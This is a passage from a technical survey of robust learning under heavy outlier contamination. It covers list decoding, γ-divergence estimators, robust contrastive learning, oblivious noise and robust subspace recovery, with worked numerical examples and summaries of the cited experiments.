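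Ignoring constants, the exponent in this lower bound is 2 for α = 0.25 and 10 for α = 0.01. Much faster algorithms may exist, since the known ones have far larger exponents. Still, no statistical query algorithm can have complexity polynomial in both d and 1/α. Much of this difficulty comes from allowing arbitrary outliers. If the data instead consist of k equally large groups, each with its own linear rule, and these rules are well separated, a known algorithm's complexity grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in k.

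### Unknown inlier fractions

Most of these algorithms need α as an input, but it can't be determined from the data. Entering a low value to be safe makes the list longer and the error larger.

*Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) studies data with k clean groups of unknown weights w₁, …, w_k and an unknown share ε of outliers. The user provides only a lower bound w_low on the group weights. The outliers may outnumber some of the groups, and can then form about ε/w_low false groups of the smallest allowed size.

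To find a group of unknown weight, the method runs a list-decoding algorithm with many guesses for the weight, from w_low up to about one third. It labels each candidate mean with the guess that produced it, then checks whether at least that share of the samples lies near the candidate. It drops candidates that fail this test and those too close to a better-supported one. Lepski's method, which checks whether estimates agree, wouldn't work here because correct estimates for two clean groups can be far apart.

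Treating the other clean groups as outliers would make the method's error for each group larger than necessary. When the groups are at least of order √log(1/w_low) apart, a preliminary step avoids this by dividing the data into sets that each contain at most one group. The step draws two balls around each candidate in an initial list, one with three times the radius of the other. If the large ball holds at most twice as many samples as the small one, the step saves the samples in the large ball as a set and removes those in the small ball from the remaining data. The saved set therefore contains all of a group that straddles the edge of the small ball.

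For Gaussian groups, the final list has k + O(ε/w_low) entries. The error for group i is of order √log(1/w̃ᵢ), where w̃ᵢ is approximately wᵢ/(wᵢ + ε), the group's share of the data when the other groups are left out. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that this error is optimal up to a constant for groups no larger than ε, unless the list is much longer.

In their main experiment, Dmitriev and colleagues generated seven groups in 100 dimensions, with weights from 0.3 down to 0.02, and added 12% outliers. Ignoring constants, the formula with w_low = 0.02 gives 7 + 6 = 13 entries, compared with 50 for a method that uses 1/w_low. For the largest group, √log(1/w̃ᵢ) is about 0.6, while √log(1/w_low) is about 2. Their method clearly outperformed ordinary list decoding and did at least as well as common clustering methods such as k-means. In a separate test on a group with weight 0.2, lowering w_low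 hardly changed the method's error, while ordinary list decoding's error increased. All the data were synthetic, and the researchers don't regard the results as conclusive for real data.

### Choosing with trusted samples

A few samples known to be clean can show which answer on the list is right. In the example with four distant clusters, one is enough. Charikar and colleagues call learning with such samples semi-verified, and estimate that choosing among L candidates takes on the order of log L trusted samples.

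Suppose there are 100 candidate means in 10,000 dimensions, the best of them is at distance 2 from the true mean, and we have four trusted samples. For every two candidates more than 8 apart, we project the average of the trusted samples onto the line through them. The candidate closer to this projection wins, and we return any candidate that never loses.

The best candidate can lose a comparison only if the average of the four trusted samples deviates from the true mean by more than 2 along that line. This average has a standard deviation of 0.5 in any direction, so the probability of such a deviation is about 0.00003. The risk that the best candidate loses any of its at most 99 comparisons is about 0.3%. If it never loses, the returned candidate is within 8 of it, and so within 10 of the true mean. The average of the trusted samples alone would be about 50 from the true mean. The number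 of trusted samples needed depends so weakly on L because the probability of a wrong comparison falls exponentially as more are added.

A smaller error requires more trusted samples. The method of Chen and colleagues needs on the order of log(L)/η², which is log²(1/α)/η⁴ for the size of their list. For α = 0.25 and η = 0.1, this is about 19,000 in any dimension, ignoring constants. Using trusted samples alone would require about d/η² = 100d of them, so the list reduces the number needed only above about 190 dimensions.

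*A Data Prism* (2017) applies the same idea to crowdsourcing, where workers judge whether statements are true but only a share α of the workers are reliable. The number of statements someone has to verify depends on α and the desired accuracy, but not on the total number of statements.

### Lists of encoders

For an encoder, a list would consist of several trained networks, at least one of which produces useful representations. None of these theorems provides such a list. Charikar and colleagues' general results cover convex losses, but a deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters. The results could apply to a linear classifier trained on the output of a fixed encoder, if the clean gradients vary little enough, but every classifier in the resulting list would depend on the same encoder.

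Choosing among trained encoders is easier than producing them. One can use trusted data to train the same kind of linear classifier on each encoder's output, then compare the classifiers on a separate clean test set. For 10 candidates, a standard bound shows that about 7,500 test images are enough to measure every accuracy to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 candidates, about 13,000 images are enough, and most of the effort goes into training the networks.

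The candidates also have to include a good one. Charikar and colleagues point out that if k trusted samples are enough to learn something, one can try about (1/α)^k random groups of k untrusted samples, because one of the groups is likely to be clean. For α = 0.25 and k = 5, this takes about 1,000 groups, which is feasible. But if a network needs 10,000 training images, only about one group in 10⁴³ is clean even with 1% outliers.

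Clustering the data first and training one network on each cluster would need far fewer candidates. But the clusters would have to separate inliers from outliers, which clusters of raw images rarely do. Clustering the images' representations instead would require an encoder that already separates inliers from outliers, perhaps one trained on other data. If the clean images were spread over all the clusters, every candidate would learn from contaminated data, and the clean test would only identify the least damaged network.

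## Theorems that tolerate heavy contamination by restricting the outliers

When outliers can be arbitrary, no single answer is reliable once they make up half of the data. Two restrictions on the outliers make a reliable answer possible, even if their share ε is large and unknown. One is separation, meaning the outliers lie where the clean distribution has almost no density. The other is oblivious noise, which is independent of the inputs.

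### The γ-divergence

A divergence measures how far a model distribution f is from the distribution of the data. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence by maximising the average of log f(x) over the samples. It is sensitive to outliers because log f(x) can be very negative at them. For the model N(0,1), log f(10) is about −51, so a few samples at 10 can outweigh many ordinary ones.

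The γ-divergence uses a power of the density instead of the logarithm. As Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, recount, Jones and colleagues introduced it in 2001, and Fujisawa and Eguchi gave it its present name in 2008. Fitting a model with it means maximising the average over the samples of

f(x)^γ / (∫ f^(1+γ))^(γ/(1+γ)),

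where γ > 0 is a setting that the user chooses. The denominator offsets the advantage that a narrow distribution would get from its higher density. As γ approaches 0, the method becomes maximum likelihood.

For the model N(μ,1), the denominator is the same for every μ, so the best μ maximises the average of exp(−γ(x − μ)²/2). Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ) = 0, with wᵢ = exp(−γ(xᵢ − μ)²/2).

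The estimate is therefore a weighted mean of the samples. With γ = 0.5, samples at distances 1, 3 and 10 from μ have weights of 0.78, 0.11 and about 10⁻¹¹. Since the weights depend on μ, an algorithm starts from a guess of μ and alternates between recomputing the weights and the mean.

Let A(μ) be the average of exp(−γ(x − μ)²/2) over the clean distribution and B(μ) its average over the outliers. With unlimited data, the method maximises (1 − ε)A(μ) + εB(μ). If B(μ) is practically zero for every μ under consideration, only (1 − ε)A(μ) is left. The factor 1 − ε scales this function without moving its maximum, so the user doesn't need to know ε.

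In practice B(μ) is never exactly zero. Kobayashi and Watanabe (2020), in *Unbiased Estimation Equation under f-Separable Bregman Distortion Measures*, define the latent bias as the difference between the value that the estimate approaches with unlimited data and the true parameter. The next table gives the latent bias for clean data from N(0,1) when all outliers lie at the same point:

| Position of the outliers | ε | Mean | Median | γ-divergence, γ = 0.5 |
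|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 | Below 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.97 | Below 10⁻⁹ |

The outliers have practically no effect at a distance of 10, but at a distance of 3 and ε = 0.4, the method does worse than the median and even the mean. These results don't contradict the lower bound for Huber contamination, because the outliers in that proof mostly lie among the inliers, where the separation assumption doesn't hold.

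### Clustered outliers

Suppose that γ = 0.5, that 60% of the data lie in a very tight cluster at 10, and that the rest come from N(0,1). At μ = 0, the average that the method maximises is 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.33, where the factor 0.82 accounts for the spread of the inliers around their mean. At μ = 10, the average is 0.6. The corresponding loss has a minimum at each of these points, and the one at the outliers is deeper. With this γ, the outliers have the deeper minimum whenever they form a very tight cluster with more than about 45% of the data.

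Outliers that are spread out do much less harm. If they lie evenly between 10 and 110, they contribute only about 0.02 at any one point when ε = 0.6. Even at ε = 0.9, the peak at the clean mean has height 0.08, compared with 0.03 among the outliers.

A user can also restrict the range of possible answers. If the mean is known to lie between −3 and 3, the best value in this range is very close to 0, even with the cluster at 10. Without such knowledge, the result depends on where the algorithm starts. Kawashima and Fujisawa (2016) prove in *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence* that each round of their reweighting algorithm lowers the loss, but they note that the loss is not convex and that the starting value matters. The median would be a bad starting point here because it is about 10.

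In d dimensions the factor 0.82 becomes 0.82^d, which is about 10⁻⁹ for d = 100. A single sample among a million then produces a higher peak at its own position than the whole clean distribution does at its centre. To prevent this, γ must shrink roughly as 1/d. But with γ = 0.01 and d = 100, an outlier shifted by 10 in one direction but otherwise like an inlier has a weight of 0.37, compared with 0.61 for a typical inlier. The filter would detect a group of such outliers from the variance they add in that direction. Weights based on distance alone reliably suppress only outliers that lie several times √d from the mean.

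Estimating an unknown scale can go wrong even without outliers. According to Kobayashi and Watanabe, Kuchibhotla and colleagues found that a genuine sample very close to 0, such as 0.0001, can create a wrong global solution when one estimates the scale of an exponential distribution. A model with a tiny scale has an extremely high density at that sample, and the denominator only partly offsets this.

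### Regression and wrong labels

In regression, the weights depend on the density of the response y given the input x, so a sample loses weight if its response is far from the model's prediction. Kawashima and Fujisawa allow the share of outliers ε(x) to vary with the input, as long as the clean noise has the same shape and spread everywhere. If the outlying responses are far enough from the true line, the loss approximately equals the loss on clean data where each input counts in proportion to 1 − ε(x). The true line minimises this clean-data loss whatever the proportions are.

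Classification is harder because a wrong label can't be an extreme value, as a response of 1,000 can. A wrong label is improbable only if the classifier is confident. The two-class version by Hung and colleagues, with γ = 1, gives a sample a weight of 0.01 if the model assigns the opposite label a probability of 99%. At a probability of 50%, both labels have the same weight, 0.71, so the method can't distinguish right labels from wrong ones near the boundary between the classes.

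Hung and colleagues show that if label errors are symmetric, meaning that both classes have the same error rate at each input, the bias term's dependence on the classifier's parameters vanishes as γ grows. This holds even if the error rate varies between inputs. A large γ therefore gives a nearly unbiased classifier, although it is less sample-efficient than maximum likelihood on clean data.

### A contrastive task with a definite target

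An encoder usually lacks a unique target. Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) provides one by assuming that an unknown invertible function mixes several hidden signals, called sources, into the measurements x. The task is to recover the sources from x alone.

This is impossible if one assumes only that the sources are independent, because infinitely many sets of independent signals could explain the same measurements. It becomes possible with an additional variable u that changes how the sources behave. In time-contrastive learning, u is the number of a time segment, and the sources vary more in some segments than in others. A network learns to predict the segment from the measurements at a single moment. With unlimited data, and if the segments differ enough, its features equal fixed functions of the individual sources, such as their absolute values, up to a linear transformation.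 A standard linear method can then separate these functions.

In permutation-contrastive learning, u is the previous measurement. The network has to distinguish real pairs of consecutive measurements from pairs made by shuffling. Both methods are forms of contrastive learning, which trains an encoder on a classification task whose labels come from the data itself.

Sasaki, Takenouchi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust contrastive learning and nonlinear ICA in the presence of outliers*, analyse how contamination affects the features. They assume that, given u, the sources have density (1 − ε(u))p* + ε(u)δ, where p* is the clean density and δ is the density of the outliers. With the usual logistic loss, the network fits the logarithm of this contaminated density, apart from terms that depend only on x or only on u. For small ε, this logarithm differs from its clean value by about ε(δ/p* − 1),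 so the features recover the right functions of the sources plus an error governed by the ratio δ/p*.

This ratio can be enormous in the tails. Suppose a clean source follows N(0,1) and 1% of the samples are outliers from N(0,9). At 0, the outliers change the log density by less than 0.01. At 5, their density is about 22,000 times the clean density, so the total density rises by a factor of about 220 and its logarithm by 5.4. The approximation would give 223 instead of 5.4, so it is better for locating distortions in the features than for estimating their size.

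### How the unknown ratio disappears

For the pair task, let r be the network's odds that a pair is real. Sasaki and colleagues replace the logistic loss with one based on the γ-divergence. A real pair earns

(r^(γ+1) / (1 + r^(γ+1)))^(γ/(γ+1)),

and a shuffled pair earns the same expression with 1 in the numerator instead of r^(γ+1). The loss is −1/γ times the logarithm of the average. Each pair earns between 0 and 1, so one badly fitting pair can lower the average only slightly. Under logistic loss, by contrast, the cost of a real pair grows without limit as its odds approach zero.

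Let ν be the total contribution of outliers among the real pairs. If ν is close to zero, the best odds are

r = (1 − ε(u)) p*(x|u) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of all measurements, including outliers. In the logarithm of r, the unknown ratio appears only as the term log(1 − ε(u)), which doesn't depend on x. If half of the samples in one segment are outliers, for example, the score of every x in that segment shifts by −0.69. The network can account for this with one constant per segment, without changing its features. The term log p(x) is just as harmless because it doesn't depend on u. At no point does the argument require ε to be small.

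It does require ν to be small. Sasaki and colleagues show that ν is small near the ideal solution if clean sources and outliers never take the same values. Outliers also occur in the shuffled pairs, but their ideal odds are zero because the clean density is zero at their values. Training may end away from the ideal solution, where this guarantee does not apply. The result also assumes unlimited data, a suitable γ and a network that reaches the right minimum.

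The network must also be unable to fit the outliers. Among all possible functions, the density ratio of the contaminated data minimises both the robust loss and the logistic loss on that data. A completely flexible network with unlimited data would therefore gain nothing from the robust loss. The gain comes from restricting the network's form, for example to ten features for ten sources. Such a network can't fit both inliers and outliers, and the robust loss shifts its fit towards the inliers.

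### Experiments with the robust loss

Sasaki and colleagues tested time-contrastive learning on ten artificial sources in 256 segments of 512 samples each. A random three-layer network mixed the sources, and another three-layer network tried to recover them. The outliers came either from a wide Laplace distribution or from a mixture of two normal distributions on opposite sides of zero. The scores are average correlations with the true sources on clean data, where 1 is perfect:

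| ε | Laplace outliers, logistic loss | Laplace outliers, robust loss (γ = 1) | Normal outliers, logistic loss | Normal outliers, robust loss (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The robust loss is clearly better, but its scores also fall as ε rises, so the contamination ratio affects the results more than it does in the theorem. Neither kind of outlier is strictly separate from the clean sources. The networks at ε = 0.10 trained for three times as many epochs as the others, which may explain why the logistic score for normal outliers rises again.

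The advantage was smaller with permutation-contrastive learning. At ε = 0.15, the logistic loss scored 0.80 and the best robust version (γ = 10) scored 0.87. At ε = 0.01, that version scored slightly below the logistic loss, so the best γ depends on a contamination ratio that the user doesn't know. In both sets of experiments, the robust networks started from parameters trained with logistic loss, to avoid bad local minima.

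The only test on real data used brain scans of one man, taken on 84 days, to infer which regions of the hippocampal area influence which. Both losses produced some connections that contradict the known anatomy. With the robust loss, these could all be explained as indirect effects through a third region, while with the logistic loss they could not. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows the true connections for certain.

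### Contaminated pairs and image encoders

Sasaki and Takenouchi (2021), in *Representation learning for maximization of MI, nonlinear ICA and nonlinear subspaces*, extend the analysis to encoders for any paired data (x, u), such as the upper and lower halves of an image. They first suppose that outliers affect only u. If these outliers lie in the tails of the model, the robust loss on contaminated data equals the loss on clean data minus log(1 − ε)/γ, plus a small error. The log term is the same for every encoder, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The error is multiplied by ε/(1 − ε), which is 9 at ε = 0.9, so under heavier contamination the outliers must lie farther out in the tails to keep the error small.

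The result doesn't carry over fully to outliers that affect both x and u, for which the paper proves only a weaker property. At ε = 0.3, 70% of the real pairs are clean, but only 49% of the shuffled pairs consist of two clean halves, and another 42% combine a clean half with an outlier. The two sets of pairs therefore no longer share the factor 1 − ε. Outliers that affect both x and u are the more realistic case for images, since an irrelevant photograph contaminates both of its halves.

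Sasaki and Takenouchi also tested the method on this harder case. They trained small convolutional networks on the two halves of images from three standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). In the contaminated versions, 30% of the training images were outliers made by randomly shuffling the pixels of an image. The table shows the percentage of test images that a linear classifier labelled correctly from the features of the upper half:

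| Dataset | Logistic loss, clean | Logistic loss, ε = 0.3 | Robust loss (γ = 5), clean | Robust loss (γ = 5), ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.6 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 44.6 |

Performance fell by at most 0.3 points with the robust loss and at most 0.4 with the logistic loss, and it rose on CIFAR-10 with the logistic loss. Among the other losses tested, the largest drop was from 91.5% to 89.3%. These results are weak evidence for the robust loss, because the outliers hardly affected the ordinary logistic loss either, but they suggest that a contrastive encoder can tolerate a large share of meaningless images. However, shuffled pixels look nothing like real images, and a network can probably handle them without giving up features it needs for the real ones.

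### Oblivious noise

In regression with oblivious contamination, the responses are y = xᵀβ + z, and only a share α of the samples needs to have small noise z. The outliers don't have to be far from the clean data.

The simplest case has a single input x that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Multiplying each response y by its input gives xy = β + xz, where z is the noise. Since x is a random sign independent of z, xz is distributed symmetrically around 0, whatever the noise is. The median of the values xy therefore estimates β.

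The error of this median is of order 1/(α√n). By chance, the numbers of samples above and below β differ by about √n. Moving the estimate by a distance t passes about αtn inliers, ignoring constants, so a shift of this order is enough to balance the two sides. With 99% of the responses corrupted and 100 million samples, the error is of order 0.01. If we knew which million samples were clean, it would be of order 0.001.

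d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, prove the corresponding result in d dimensions. For normal inputs and a sample size of at least order d/α², the squared error is of order

d/(α²n).

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For any fixed α above zero, the error vanishes as the sample grows. It still vanishes if α shrinks towards zero, as long as α²n grows faster than d.

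The estimator minimises the Huber loss, which is quadratic for residuals up to 2 and linear beyond. The user must know the rough scale of the clean noise, but not α. The outliers' contributions to the gradient are bounded and largely cancel at the true β, as in the tanh sum that gave confidence intervals for regression without knowledge of ε. The average gradient there is therefore of order √(d/n). The samples with small residuals give the loss a curvature of order α, and dividing the gradient by this curvature gives an error of order √(d/n)/α. The loss is convex, so unlike the γ-divergence it can't have a deeper minimum far away.

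For normal inputs with independent coordinates, d'Orsi and colleagues also give a simple, fast algorithm. It estimates each coordinate j of β by the median of yᵢ/xᵢⱼ over the samples. The other coordinates at first act as additional noise, so the algorithm subtracts the fitted values from the responses and repeats the procedure on fresh samples, which shrinks this noise each round. It needs an upper bound on the length of β, and its squared error is larger by a factor of order log d.

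The inputs don't have to be normally distributed, but each coefficient must affect more than a few samples. If one input variable is nonzero in only five samples and α = 0.1, all five responses are corrupted with probability 0.59, and that variable's coefficient then can't be estimated from the data.

These guarantees require the noise to be independent of the inputs. Xie and colleagues note that if outliers can affect the inputs as well as the responses, the best possible error is of order √(d/n) + ε. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.11 for d = 100, a million samples and ε = 0.1, compared with 0.011 for oblivious noise.

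### Oblivious noise in gradients

Networks learn from noisy gradients, but *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise* (Diakonikolas, Park and colleagues, 2024) shows that no similar result holds when oblivious noise corrupts half or more of the gradients. Suppose we want to minimise x², whose gradient is 2x, and the noise is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. We then observe 2x − 2, 2x or 2x + 2. We would observe the same values if the function were (x − 1)² and the noise were 0, 2 or 4. The first function has its minimum at 0 and the second at 1, and we can't tell them apart however much data we collect. In regression, the random signs of the inputs made the noise cancel, but nothing makes it cancel here.

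The difference between the gradients at two points can still be estimated, because the noise has the same distribution at both. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to return a short list of solutions. They apply list-decodable mean estimation once, at the starting point, to get a few candidates for the true gradient there. At later points they estimate how much the gradient has changed and shift every candidate by the same amount, so the list doesn't grow. When the share of corrupted gradients is small enough, the list has a single entry.

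Contaminated training samples usually violate even this assumption. The gradient of a mislabelled image depends on the network's current parameters, so the noise it adds changes as the network learns.

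## Theorems for linear representations

The simplest encoder multiplies an input of p numbers by a matrix and returns r numbers, where r is much smaller than p. The information it preserves depends only on an r-dimensional subspace of the input space. Two matrices that correspond to the same subspace give representations that are equally useful to a linear classifier, so learning such an encoder means finding a subspace.

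### One large outlier

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method, chooses the subspace with the smallest sum of squared distances to the data. Suppose 1,000 inliers lie on a line through the origin, with an average squared distance of 1 from the origin, and one outlier lies at distance M in a perpendicular direction. The sum is M² for the true line and 1,000 for the line through the origin and the outlier. Once M exceeds 32, PCA returns a line perpendicular to the true one.

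Adding up the distances without squaring them reduces an outlier's influence. Lerman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery*, study an algorithm that does this by repeating PCA, each time weighting every point by one over its distance from the current subspace. If the inliers are normally distributed, the outlier now has to be about 800 away to do the same damage. Maunu and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers*, note that very large outliers still cause failure, so they first rescale every point to length 1. The result then depends on how many outliers there are and which directions they lie in.

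"Robust PCA" usually refers to a different problem, in which individual entries of the data matrix are wrong, such as dead pixels scattered over many photographs. When whole samples are wrong, such as photographs that don't belong in the collection, researchers call the problem robust subspace recovery. Lerman and colleagues warn that methods for one problem typically do badly on the other.

### Outliers in general position

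Suppose the inliers lie exactly on an r-dimensional subspace and the outliers are in general position, meaning that they have no linear structure of their own. Any p points are then linearly independent unless more than r of them are inliers. Hardt and Moitra (2012), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Robust Subspace Recovery*, turn this into an algorithm:

1. Draw p points at random.
2. If they are linearly independent, draw again.
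3. Otherwise, find a weighted sum of the points that equals zero. The points with nonzero weights are all inliers, and they span the subspace.

A draw of p points contains αp inliers on average, which is more than r exactly when the inlier fraction α is above r/p. For r = 10 and p = 100, the threshold is 10%. With 12% inliers, about two draws in three contain the 11 inliers that the algorithm needs. An older method, RANSAC, draws r points and needs all of them to be inliers, which in this example happens about once in 1.6 billion draws. *RANSAC Algorithms for Subspace Recovery and Subspace Clustering* (2017) notes that Hardt and Moitra's algorithm doesn't need r as an input.

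This doesn't contradict the barrier at one half, because outliers in general position can't form a second subspace. Requiring inliers to lie exactly in the subspace is a stronger assumption than it looks, since even slight noise makes any p points independent. Hardt and Moitra give a version for noisy inliers, but it requires a clear gap between the determinants of nearly dependent and independent sets of points.

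They give evidence that no fast algorithm works on every dataset below the threshold. They turn each node of a graph into a coordinate and each edge into a vector that is nonzero only at the coordinates of its two end nodes. If a small group of nodes has nearly all its edges inside the group, the vectors for these edges lie in a subspace of unusually low dimension. An algorithm that finds the subspace would therefore detect such groups, a task that many computer scientists conjecture is hard. For r = p − 1, the problem is known to be NP-hard.

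These hard examples are far from ordinary data. In principle, 11 inliers identify a 10-dimensional subspace when everything else is in general position, however many outliers there are. Lerman and Zhang (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Subspace-Constrained Tyler's Estimator*, prove that a fast iterative method can succeed below the threshold if it starts close enough to the true subspace, the inliers are well spread and the outliers aren't too closely aligned. They were motivated by a computer vision problem with r = 8 and p = 9, where the threshold would allow at most one outlier in nine points.

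### Outliers on a line

An adversary can defeat Hardt and Moitra's algorithm by putting all the outliers on one line through the origin. Any two of them are then linearly dependent, and the algorithm may return the adversary's line.

Tyler's M-estimator is a classical estimate of the shape of a covariance matrix that does not depend on the lengths of the points. It starts with any positive definite matrix Σ, gives each point x the weight 1/(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), recomputes Σ from the weighted points and repeats. *The Sharp Phase Transition of Tyler's M-Estimator for Robust Subspace Recovery* (Lerman and Zhang, 2026) proves that the estimator converges to the true subspace if α is at least r/p and no other subspace contains as many points per dimension.

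If the outliers all lie on one line, the condition holds only if there are more than r inliers for each outlier, because a line has one dimension. The inlier fraction must therefore exceed r/(r + 1), or about 91% for r = 10. If the inliers are in general position within their subspace, a line is the worst case, so an inlier fraction above this threshold is enough for any outliers.

| Outliers, for r = 10 and p = 100 | Inliers needed in principle | Share sufficient for the fast methods above |
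|---|---|---|
| General position | 11 points | Just over 10% |
| Arbitrary | Just over half | Just over 91% |

The figure of one half comes from Maunu and Lerman. The best rival subspace an adversary can create contains all the outliers and r − 1 inliers, so the true subspace contains the most points as long as the inliers outnumber the outliers by at least r. A form of RANSAC can find the true subspace by repeatedly drawing r points and accepting their span only if it contains more than half of the data. With 60% inliers, this takes about 165 draws for r = 10, but about 10²² for r = 100.

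One can also give up on finding the exact subspace. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time guarantee that assumes nothing about the arrangement of inliers or outliers. If a 20-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space contains all but a share ε of the points, the algorithm finds a subspace of at most 90 dimensions that is close to all but a share of order 10ε. Such a subspace would compress the data very little if used as an encoder.

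### Lists of subspaces

When most samples are arbitrary outliers, an algorithm can only guarantee a short list of candidate subspaces, as in mean estimation. Raghavendra and Yau (2020), in *List Decodable Subspace Recovery*, gave one of the first two efficient algorithms, with an error that grows with the dimension. Bakshi and Kothari (2020), in *List-Decodable Subspace Recovery*, removed the dependence on dimension. Their algorithm returns on the order of 1/α subspaces, where α is the fraction of inliers, and the best of these has an error of order 1/α.

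They measure the error by the Frobenius distance between projection matrices, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. Two r-dimensional subspaces are farthest apart when they are perpendicular, at a distance of √(2r). For α = 0.1 and r = 10, this maximum is about 4.5, so an error bound of 10 rules out no r-dimensional subspace. For r = 1,000, the maximum is about 45, and a candidate within 10 of the true subspace overlaps with it at least as much as if the two shared 950 of their 1,000 dimensions.

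The theorem requires a prohibitive number of samples, on the order of (p log p/α)¹⁶, which is more than 10⁵⁸ for p = 100 and α = 0.1. Smaller errors are possible only if the inliers don't concentrate near any hyperplane of their subspace, a condition that normally distributed data meet. *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022) gives an algorithm that reaches any desired accuracy with a list whose length doesn't depend on that accuracy, but the exponent in its running time is of order 1/α¹², or about 17 million at α = 0.25. However, a rough candidate may be enough, because Lerman and Zhang show that their iterative method can converge to the exact subspace from a list entry that is close enough to it.

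### When whole tasks are outliers

*Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) learns a subspace from many related tasks, some of which are contaminated. Suppose T = 100 hospitals each want to predict recovery times from p = 80 measurements and have data on n = 150 patients. In a clean hospital, the recovery time is y = xᵀβ plus noise. Each clean hospital has its own coefficient vector β, but all these vectors lie in or near the same r-dimensional subspace. In an unknown share ε of the hospitals, the data may follow any distribution.

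The coefficient vectors play the role of the data points in subspace recovery, except that the learner has to estimate them first. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate least-squares regression for each task, and put the estimated coefficient vectors side by side in a p × T matrix.
2. Divide the matrix by √T and compute its singular value decomposition. Keep the directions whose singular values are at least τ, and refit each task using only these k directions.
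3. Refit each task once more with all p coefficients, adding a penalty proportional to the distance from the fit in step 2.

A singular value in step 2 is the root mean square of the tasks' coefficients along its direction. Outlier tasks can add to this average but can't cancel what the clean tasks contribute. In every discarded direction, the root mean square over all tasks is below τ, so over the clean tasks alone it is below τ/√(1 − ε), which is only about 2.2τ at ε = 0.8. The clean coefficients therefore have only a small component outside the kept subspace.

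If the clean tasks share exactly the same subspace, use all of its directions and have coefficient vectors of similar length, the error for each clean task is, up to a constant, at most

√(k/n) + √(r/n) + √(pr/((1 − ε)nT)) + √(log T/n).

The first term is the error in estimating k coefficients from one task's data. The next two come from the error in the subspace, and the last makes the bound hold for all clean tasks at once. If the clean subspaces differ slightly, the bound gains a term that grows with the difference.

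The contamination ratio ε also has an effect through k, which can be as large as r plus the number of dimensions that the outlier tasks' coefficients span. Sharing therefore helps only if the outlier tasks are few or their coefficients span few dimensions.

A method that returns a single subspace can work with ε above one half because it doesn't have to decide which tasks are clean. If two groups of hospitals use different 10-dimensional subspaces, the method keeps all 20 dimensions. Each hospital's own data then determine which of those dimensions it uses, so a clean task's data serve as its trusted samples.

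### The fallback to single-task accuracy

Step 3 limits the damage when the shared subspace is useless. The penalty grows in proportion to the distance rather than the squared distance, so its pull on the estimate has a maximum strength. Huang and colleagues set this maximum so that the pull can move a task's estimate by at most about √((p + log T)/n), which is also the order of the error from fitting the task alone. The final error is therefore at most a constant multiple of the single-task error.

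With enough outlier tasks, an adversary can always make k = p, which removes any gain from sharing. For example, if p = 80 and r = 10, the coefficients of 70 outlier tasks can span the remaining 70 dimensions.

The fallback needs enough data to fit each task alone, since the theorem requires n to be at least a constant times p + log T. The theorem gives no guarantee for tasks with few samples, where a shared representation would be most useful.

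### Simulations with up to 80% contaminated tasks

Huang and colleagues simulated tasks of the same size as in the hospital example, with r = 10. The outlier tasks also followed linear models, but with coefficients that were ten times as large and lay in a different 10-dimensional subspace. At every ε from 0 to 0.8, the new method had a lower worst-case error over the clean tasks than separate regressions. It performed about as well without step 3, so the subspace was good.

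The main comparison was with a 2023 method by Tian, Gu and Feng, which keeps exactly r directions and shortens the longest coefficient vectors. Even with the true values of r and ε, its subspace gave larger errors than separate regressions from about ε = 0.1 upward. Its own version of step 3 only brought its accuracy back to that of separate regressions. In another test, where the outlier tasks had very small coefficients, shortening the longest vectors harmed the clean tasks instead once the outliers were the majority.

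The advantage shrank in a harder test, where the outlier coefficients spanned 65 of the 80 dimensions and r was 5. The number of kept directions and the error both rose with ε, but the method still beat separate regressions.

These gains go beyond what the theorem predicts. For the first simulation at ε = 0.5, with k = 20, the four terms of the bound add up to 1.1, ignoring constants, compared with 0.75 for fitting each task alone. But the simulated outliers were random and perpendicular to the clean subspace, which makes them much milder than the outliers the theorem allows.

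### Setting the threshold

Huang and colleagues describe their method as needing no knowledge of ε, but their formula for the threshold does depend on it. Apart from a term for differences between the clean subspaces, τ is of order √((p + |S|)/(nT)), where |S| = (1 − ε)T is the number of clean tasks. In the simulations they replace |S| by T and use

τ = 2.5√((p + T)/(nT)).

This change is small. It raises the threshold by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ε), and in the hospital example at ε = 0.8 by a factor of only 1.34, from 0.20 to 0.27. But contamination also weakens the clean signal. In the first simulation, a typical clean direction has a singular value of about 1.15 at ε = 0 and 0.52 at ε = 0.8. With only 20 clean tasks left, some directions are much weaker than that, and the number of kept directions drops slightly.

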